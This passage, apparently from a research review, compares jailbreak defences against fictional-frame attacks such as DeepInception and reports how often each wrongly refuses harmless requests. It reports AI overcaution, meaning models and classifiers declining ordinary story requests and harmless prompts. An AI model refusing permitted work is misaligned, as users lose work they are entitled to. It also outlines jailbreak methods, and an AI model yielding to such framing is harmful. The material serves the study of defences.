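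The drop from 86% to less than 5% is an overall result, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers work against fictional frames in particular. The nearest evidence is the forum test, in which filters blocked about half of the requests to Claude Opus and Sonnet, but that test's prompt combined several techniques.

### The cost to harmless requests

Li and colleagues found that in-context defence led models to decline ordinary requests for stories. After seeing several examples of refusals, a model may refuse a request simply because it asks for a story. In the door-code example, a chatbot with this defence might refuse someone who only wanted a story about a night porter. Li and colleagues give examples of the problem but no rate, so it's unclear how common it was.

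Mia and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off for 16 defences. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B; the harmless requests came from XSTest.

| Defence | How it works | DeepInception successes | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42% | 8.0% |
| In-context defence | Adds examples of refusals | 16% | 7.2% |
| Self-reminder | Adds a safety instruction | 8% | 22.0% |
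| Goal prioritisation | Tells the model to put safety first | 12% | 17.6% |
| SafeProbing | Checks for danger while the model writes | 2% | 6.4% |
| SmoothLLM | Makes random changes to the prompt | 6% | 10.0% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt | 0% | 33.2% |
| JBShield | Adjusts the model's internal states | 0% | 87.6% |
| Prompt Guard | Rejects suspicious prompts | 0% | 100% |

Prompt Guard's perfect score against DeepInception is meaningless because it also rejected every harmless request. JBShield rejected nearly as many. SafeProbing had the best combination of results, but it roughly doubled the response time on Qwen3.5-4B, the other model in the study. The self-reminder raised refusals of harmless requests by 14 points on Llama but by only 2.4 points on Qwen.

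In-context defence caused no increase in Llama's refusals on XSTest. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding, but the two tests used different kinds of requests. XSTest mostly contains short questions with alarming words, and a model could answer all of those while still declining to write a story.

XSTest has also become too easy for the newest models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models in September and found that they declined between 0.4% and 2.8% of its harmless requests. On FalseReject, a newer set designed to provoke mistaken refusals, they declined between 15.2% and 45.2%. A defence that appears to add no mistaken refusals on XSTest may therefore add many on other harmless requests.

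The same study counted the model's own refusals separately from blocks by the service's classifier. On the OR-Bench-Hard prompt set, the classifier blocked 17.4% of harmless prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model declined another 6.2%. Training Opus 5 to refuse fewer harmless requests would not remove the classifier's blocks, which made up almost three-quarters of the total.

All these refusal rates are for harmless requests in general. Measuring the rate for harmless fiction would require a set of requests for ordinary stories, some about crime or violence, and a judge that could also detect when a model had agreed to write a story but left out the plot.

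An example from Han and colleagues shows why such a test matters for consistency training. A user asks for a film scene in which a fraudster contacts and tries to trick a victim. The defended model refuses and recommends a more positive subject, which the paper presents as a success. The request came from an attack, but a screenwriter could ask for much the same scene. Training a model to ignore the frame assumes that the frame never changes the right response, but for fiction it sometimes does.

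Cao and colleagues trained models to respond to self-harm requests with support instead of complying or refusing, and tested them on 153 requests disguised with PAIR, PAP or DeepInception. Two judge models preferred these replies to those of a system with an output filter in 70% to 83% of cases. The equivalent for fiction would be to write the scene but leave out the dangerous steps, which a filter that can only block responses cannot do.
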